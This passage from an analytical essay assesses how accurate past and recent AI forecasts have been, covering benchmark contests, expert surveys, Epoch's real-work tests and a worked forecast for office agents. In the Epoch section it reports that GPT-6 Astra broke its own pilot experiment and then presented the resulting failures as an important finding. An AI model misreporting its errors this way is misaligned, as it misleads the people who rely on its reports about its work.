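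Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into four groups. The share of forecasts that were for 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people working specifically on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everybody else. The groups seem to differ, although the data are sparse. The corrected numbers don't show that experts are more accurate, because hardly any of the deadlines had passed.

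Armstrong and Sotala also compared the current forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and found much the same spread of waiting times in both. They took this as a reason to distrust the current forecasts, but it is a weak one, because only forecasts with fairly short deadlines could have failed by 2012. The database also has an entry for Darrach, whom Grace lists among those in the wrong group, so the statistics include the doubtful Life article. A follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

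Forecasts about reading machines had shorter deadlines than forecasts about human-level AI. Reifler gave two years. Bar-Hillel's sources, Minot and McCarthy gave five or less, and the 1974 panel gave about five. Suen, who gave twenty, was the exception. Reading machines were products people hoped to sell or projects they wanted funded, and neither buyers nor funders have much use for a date twenty years away.

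### Patterns by type of forecast

The eight forecasts of a capability by a date are the largest group, and by the stricter criterion all of them were too early, seven by 20 years or more. McCarthy's was too early by only about three years. He was the only one forecasting a cheaper version of something that already worked, since Grafix I had been reading books for years. Armstrong and Sotala think people are much better at forecasting "grind", meaning work that mostly takes time and money, than at forecasting insight. McCarthy's result fits that idea, but it is one case, and the sales forecasts for pen computers, which also started from working products, were all too high.

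Only two people or organisations gave a number on a fixed test. NIST's target was either met or narrowly missed, and systems passed Karpathy's ceiling after 20 months. Two cases are too few to show that numerical forecasts are more accurate, and NIST's figure was a goal that it was helping developers to reach. But they do show that numbers leave less room for argument. Karpathy could look up the scores in 2015 and say he had been wrong. Changing the photographs moves NIST's result from 0.8% to 2.6%, while changing the criterion moves Minot's by 32 years.

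Dreyfus, Hofstadter and Karpathy each named a limit on what machines could do, without a deadline. Machines have passed all three limits, if Dreyfus and Hofstadter are taken at their word. This is weaker evidence against such predictions than it looks, because a claim that a limit is permanent can be proved wrong but never proved right. A list of settled cases will therefore contain only the failures.

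Doubts with a deadline did better. By the stricter criterion, Oettinger, Shannon and the Bell Labs researchers were right, and Vapnik was right in his bet against a theory but wrong in his bet against neural networks. That makes four out of five, but only Shannon was right by the looser criterion. Three of the four successes also depend on how we interpret vague deadlines. We read "the foreseeable future" as ten years, for example, and Oettinger would have been wrong if he had meant thirty.

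## How far the lessons apply to AI forecasts today

The old record contains only eight forecasts that a capability would arrive by a given date, and hardly any of the forecasters said how to judge them. Since 2016 researchers have collected hundreds of forecasts about AI, most with deadlines, probabilities and resolution criteria fixed in advance. Researchers can use these to test four lessons that the history of reading machines and face recognition suggests: people forecast scores on fixed tests more accurately than open-ended abilities, machines match people on tests well before they reach routine use, experts extrapolate from the current method, and success on restricted input misleads forecasters.

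### Scores on fixed tests

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Entrants, including superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-term questions), predicted, among other things, the best score any AI model would have a year later on MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model got 50%.

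Another group did better three years later. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

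The table shows both sets of forecasts. The last column gives the expected gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower means forecasters expected too little.

| Benchmark | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, for June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 54% |
| MATH, for June 2022 | about 7% | 13% | 50% | 14% |
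| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, experts = 1), for 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), for 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions), for 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), for 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), for 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

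The starting scores for 2025 include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some forecasters had not taken into account. Some of the good forecasts were easier to make than others. SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and could not go much above 90%, so almost any sensible guess would have been within about 15 points of the final score. FrontierMath could have ended anywhere from 24% upwards, so the forecast of 40% was either impressive or lucky.

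A much larger tournament had less flattering results. Open Philanthropy funded 111 questions about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not lean high or low, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they expected too much, they were often far off. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and their median.

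Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by how much probability it placed near the true value, and an even spread over the whole range scores 0. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions on the site. About three forecasts in ten did no better than an even spread. Every question had a numerical answer and a rule for settling it, so precise questions alone do not make AI easy to forecast. Prieto also doubts that all the questions measured AI progress. The supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The excess optimism about computing and papers is therefore less informative than the pessimism about benchmarks.

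Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject experts in a tournament of 169 people, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but they differed on AI benchmarks. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt judged in 2023 that the machine learning researchers had forecast MMLU and MATH reasonably well, while the superforecasters had again underestimated progress.

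Both groups in that tournament also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending reached the bottom of that range about seven years early.

The people who forecast 2025 benchmarks well were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40%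 of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year instead of 3.4-fold.

The lesson about fixed tests therefore holds in a weaker form. Forecasters did well in 2025 on tests with a recent trend to extend, but forecasts of revenue, MATH and supercomputers were poor even though each had a clear number to predict.

### Milestones in words

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers for the year by which machines would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander scored the answers with the help of judges. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later or not at all. The only miss outside the experts' 90% range was the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human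 players by then.

The errors differed by subject, even though the six-six split between them suggests good calibration overall. According to Planned Obsolescence, progress was slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. They had expected a program that could transcribe speech in a variety of accents as well as a person in 2026, but the judges dated it to 2022. The survey would therefore have led someone planning a call centre to expect automation too late, and someone planning a laundry to expect it too early.

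Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. By 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast. None could have come later by then, because every median was 2024 or later. But eight of the nine came before even the start of the experts' 90% range. Three had already happened when the survey went out, including beating a World Series of Poker champion, which a program did in 2019 and the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the experts had put them four to ten years away.

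The experts also did poorly at predicting the order in which machines would learn to do tasks. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their answers depended heavily on wording too. In 2016 their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

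Alexander's scores are already out of date for one of the hardest milestones. The 2016 experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 experts expected it in 2037. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. That is 40 years earlier than the first forecast and 11 earlier than the second.

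The 2025 survey also had questions about categories instead of scores, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill. Nobody could settle the fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. This is a flaw in the design, because a company that sets the categories can unintentionally determine whether a forecast about them comes true.

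### Which way each group erred

| Forecasters | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | language, programming, mathematical proof | games, robotics |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MMLU and MATH scores | neither score |
| Metaculus forecasters, tournament analysed in 2023 | benchmark scores | computing power, research papers |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | answering questions, writing essays, mathematical proof | no deadline had passed when Alexander scored it |
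| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | benchmark scores, cost of training | not clear for AI |
| Subject experts, 2022 tournament | cost of training | not clear for AI |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | hacking, computer use, revenue, weapons risk rating | software repair, public concern about AI |

The forecasters' clearest overestimate for 2025 was of public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

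The old forecasts were mostly too early and recent ones have mostly been too late, at least for work that a machine can do entirely on a computer. The two groups should be compared by the same criterion, though. Judges of the recent milestones asked whether some AI system could do the task, which is the looser of the two criteria used to score the old forecasts. The old forecasts had a median error of only half a year by that criterion and 26 years by the stricter one. Adding 26 years to the researchers' dates in the 2022 survey would have made the forecasts worse for all nine milestones that were reached early.

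### Extrapolating the current method

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" gave forecasters good reason to expect little progress. It reported that accuracy on the benchmark rose very slowly as models grew, and that the field would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, combined a much larger network with further training on scientific text, and took the most common of many attempted answers. As with Karpathy's ceiling for CIFAR-10, the forecast fit the methods of the time but was badly wrong about the following year.

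But some forecasters in the 2025 survey made the opposite mistake. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many had not extended the existing trend. They argued that the tasks looked hard, or that companies would not want to publish high scores in hacking. Extending the trend would have given them more accurate forecasts. On FrontierMath, o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24% with a new way of training models to reason at length, and people who assumed that the method would keep improving came very close to the actual score.

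Extrapolation therefore worked in the year after a change of method and failed in the year of the change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, explains why a good record may hide this weakness. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a slightly better record than one who says 2% until it happens, which typically takes decades. Tournaments with short deadlines may reward the habit of predicting little change, and the best performers then bring that habit to questions about AI. The choice among good forecasters also matters, since Sempere's group expected more from AI than the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited.

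Forecasters can learn from such a miss. In 2021, Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the Hypermind entrants did. A year later he published new forecasts as ranges, and the July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both near the middle.

The lesson still applies, but the direction of the errors matters too. In the seven benchmark forecasts above, the actual gain ranged from about half to seven times the expected gain, with a median of 1.35 times. So a forecaster today should extend the current trend and allow more room for results above it than below it.

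### Tests and routine use

Machines have sometimes been put to use before they matched people on a test. Banks were using cheque readers long before programs matched people on MNIST, while passport gates came a year after the first comparison of face recognition programs with people.

Recent AI also shows both orders. On RE-Bench, models surpassed human experts in 2025 on small machine learning problems with quick feedback. That result does not extend to whole research projects, as the experiments below show. Meanwhile, companies spend heavily on AI for coding, although it still makes mistakes that a good employee would not. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding is soaring.

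A simple calculation predicts the order better than a test score does. Suppose a task takes a person *t* minutes, checking a machine's attempt takes *c* minutes, and the attempt is good with probability *p*. If a failed attempt means doing the task by hand, the person spends on average

$$c + (1-p)\,t$$

minutes, which is less than *t* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*t*. For a one-hour task with a five-minute check, a machine that succeeds one time in ten already saves time. If the check takes 50 minutes, the machine has to succeed more than 83% of the time. Costs other than time matter as well, especially the cost of an error that the check misses, but the formula explains why reading cheques came before reading census forms, and why AI writes code (which programmers can partly check by running it) before it writes research papers.

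The lesson is wrong as stated, because although success on a test and routine use come at different times, either can come first. A forecaster also needs to know how much work it takes to check a system's output.

### Clean tasks and real work

Epoch AI has run the most direct recent experiment on whether success with easy material carries over. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that in the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent all of the work back for revision if a person had submitted it.

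The models made errors that a benchmark with fixed answers rarely catches. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that required judgement.

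Newer models narrowed the gap within weeks but did not close it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index is therefore a weak guide to performance on real work. Similarly, NIST found in the 1990s that error rates on separate characters did not predict which system would read census forms best.

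The result has limits because Epoch set the standard and did the grading itself, and its work is research and writing, not bookkeeping or customer service. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has learned to do makes AI look worse on the tasks that remain.

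Mathematics is the main counterexample. FrontierMath looks like a restricted test, since people chose its problems and a computer can check the answers, but progress on such problems was followed by proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. Mathematics may differ from Epoch's tasks because a proof can be checked however hard it is to find, so a model can practise and discard its failures both on the test and in research. Success on a restricted test misleads when the restriction removes part of the job, as when machines read only typed characters of equal width and so did not have to separate the letters. Fixing the answers in advance removes little of the work in mathematics but much of the work in designing an experiment.

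### The case that the old record transfers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but say that most evaluations of whether AI can do AI research use verifiable tasks, which would make forecasts based on them too optimistic. When their project tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

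They also argue that people and organisations set the pace of change more than the technology does. For example, a model might find a promising drug, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety. Two of the three had made a longer version of the argument in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The US Postal Service's address readers fit this view, because they could save labour only once barcodes and remote clerks were in place.

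Vague claims are as common as they were in 1959. Misha Yagudin, who helped Sempere draw up his list of difficulties, knows of at least five definitions of human-level artificial general intelligence. Forecasts on such questions still change a lot with the news. Alexander describes a Metaculus question about a general AI system whose median date was 2055 at first, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose again. It dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a model that was larger than its predecessors but not very different. If the estimate when Alexander wrote in 2023 was right, the estimate three years earlier was about 25 years off.

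The argument from bottlenecks has the same weakness as Minot's "economic push" in 1959. Any delay can count as evidence for it unless someone specifies in advance which bottleneck will delay which use, and for how long. The slow public adoption it describes is also hard to reconcile with revenue in 2025, when spending on AI by companies and consumers grew much faster than even a group of enthusiasts expected, though revenue measures what people buy and not what they achieve with it.

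### The case that it does not

The earlier machines each did one job. A cheque reader could not read an envelope, and success with one kind of handwriting was a poor sign of success with another. A single general model now transcribes 18th-century letters, writes essays and fixes software, so improving the model improves its performance on all these tasks. This weakens the best reason for forecasters to discount success on a related task.

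Funders and researchers are also far less likely to abandon the work halfway, as they did with reading machines in the 1960s and again in the 1990s. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that investment in AI infrastructure is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion in 2026, more than the $520 billion that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024. New computing capacity for AI is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Growth this fast cannot continue for decades, but the forecasts at issue concern the next few years.

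Matthews concludes more broadly that people who took transformative AI seriously in 2015 deserve more trust now. Two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, ranked third and fourteenth among 421 forecasters in 2025. This evidence is real but selective, because some forecasters will always rank near the top and people now repeat striking successes, as they repeated striking failures in the 1960s. Matthews also works for a funder that has supported much of this community.

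The reason with no precedent in the old record is that AI may speed up its own development. Cheque readers did not help to design their successors. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the forecaster who expected such a researcher soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

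The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the same direction that month. Epoch AI had quoted his earlier view that AI was becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, mathematics is the wrong field to generalise from, because its results are easy to check. But parts of AI research are easy to check too, such as whether a new training method lowers the error rate.

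Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast that month, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These forecasts predict an open-ended ability by a date, the type of forecast with the worst past record. They are better made than most earlier forecasts because they include probabilities and near deadlines, so readers can score them soon. But the AI Futures Project's exception for a deliberate slowdown will be as hard to check as the condition McCarthy attached to his forecast unless the project defines it.

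In most of the studies since 2016, forecasters expected AI to improve on benchmarks more slowly than it did, so the past delays in building capable reading and face recognition machines seem a poor guide to general models. The delays between building a capable machine and trusting it without checking seem a better guide. They came from the consequences of errors and the variety of real material, and Epoch's tasks suggest that both still matter.

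### A worked forecast: operating a computer

AI agents can now operate ordinary office software by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scores 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, taking about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Scores on the original OSWorld, the test in the table above, also reached 72.6% at the end of 2025, but the tests are different and the match is a coincidence.

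Someone forecasting in December 2026 when such agents will do routine office work has to predict both when they will match people on tests and when they will be in routine use, since the demonstration has already happened. The history of machine reading and face recognition is a reason to make separate forecasts for routine use with and without staff handling the exceptions.

| Milestone | Criterion | Deadline | Probability |
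|---|---|---|---|
| Test parity | An outside tester gives at least 300 unpublished office tasks to an agent on general sale and to experienced office workers, with the same instructions and time limits, and the agent completes at least as many | end of 2027 | 70–85% |
| Routine use with checking | In a national statistics office's survey, at least a quarter of employers with 250 or more staff say that agents operate their office software every week, with staff handling exceptions | end of 2028 | 55–75% |
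| Routine use without checking | In the same survey, at least a quarter say that agents run an office process in which no employee reviews individual cases | end of 2028 | 25–40% |

The tester must be independent because OpenAI's risk categories showed what can happen when a company controls the criterion. If nobody publishes such a test or survey within six months of the deadline, that forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

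The base rate for AI matching human scores on a test is high. In the original OSWorld paper, human testers completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. With 361 tasks, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so the model was level with people, not measurably ahead. On RE-Bench, AI also went from well below the human level to slightly above it that year. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, so two successes in two cases give a probability of three in four, or 75%. Using unpublished tasks should lower that probability, because scores usually fall on material that developers have not seen, but the head start models have gained since 2025 should raise it by roughly the same amount.

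Past cases show how long routine use with checking took to arrive after a machine first matched people on a related test. Cheque readers came three or four years after the digit results of 1992 and 1993, passport gates came about one year after 2006, and photo tagging came about three years before machines matched people. The end of 2028 is three years after the original OSWorld result, so these delays put the chance of routine use at a quarter of large employers by then at somewhat better than even. That is a higher bar than use at the first few banks, but installing software is much cheaper than installing sorting machines.

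Routine use without checking has hardly any precedent. Clerks still handled the cheques and letters that machines rejected, staff stood by at passport gates, and London police officers checked each alert. Laplace's rule turns none out of four into a chance of one in six, or 17%, assuming the old record transfers to AI. If AI beats top experts at nearly everything before the deadline, the chance of routine use without checking might be 60%, since employers would still need time to reorganise and to decide who pays for mistakes. Erdil puts the chance of such a leap at 20%, which gives a combined forecast of about 26%. Using 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, gives about 39%. These blends are rough because Erdil and the AI Futures Project define the leap differently. The 13-point gap between them is smaller than the gap between the forecasts with and without checking.

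For a Brier score each range needs a single number, and the midpoints are 78%, 65% and 33%.

If agents score 15 points lower on unpublished tasks than on published ones, the forecast for test parity by the end of 2027 should move closer to 50%. If employers report that checking an agent's work takes nearly as long as doing it, the forecast for routine use with checking should fall below 50%. If an insurer covers the errors of unreviewed agents at an ordinary price, that should raise the forecast for use without review more than any benchmark result could. A court ruling that makes employers bear the whole cost of those errors should lower it. Another record score on OSWorld 2.0 should barely change any of these forecasts, because the current trend already implies one.
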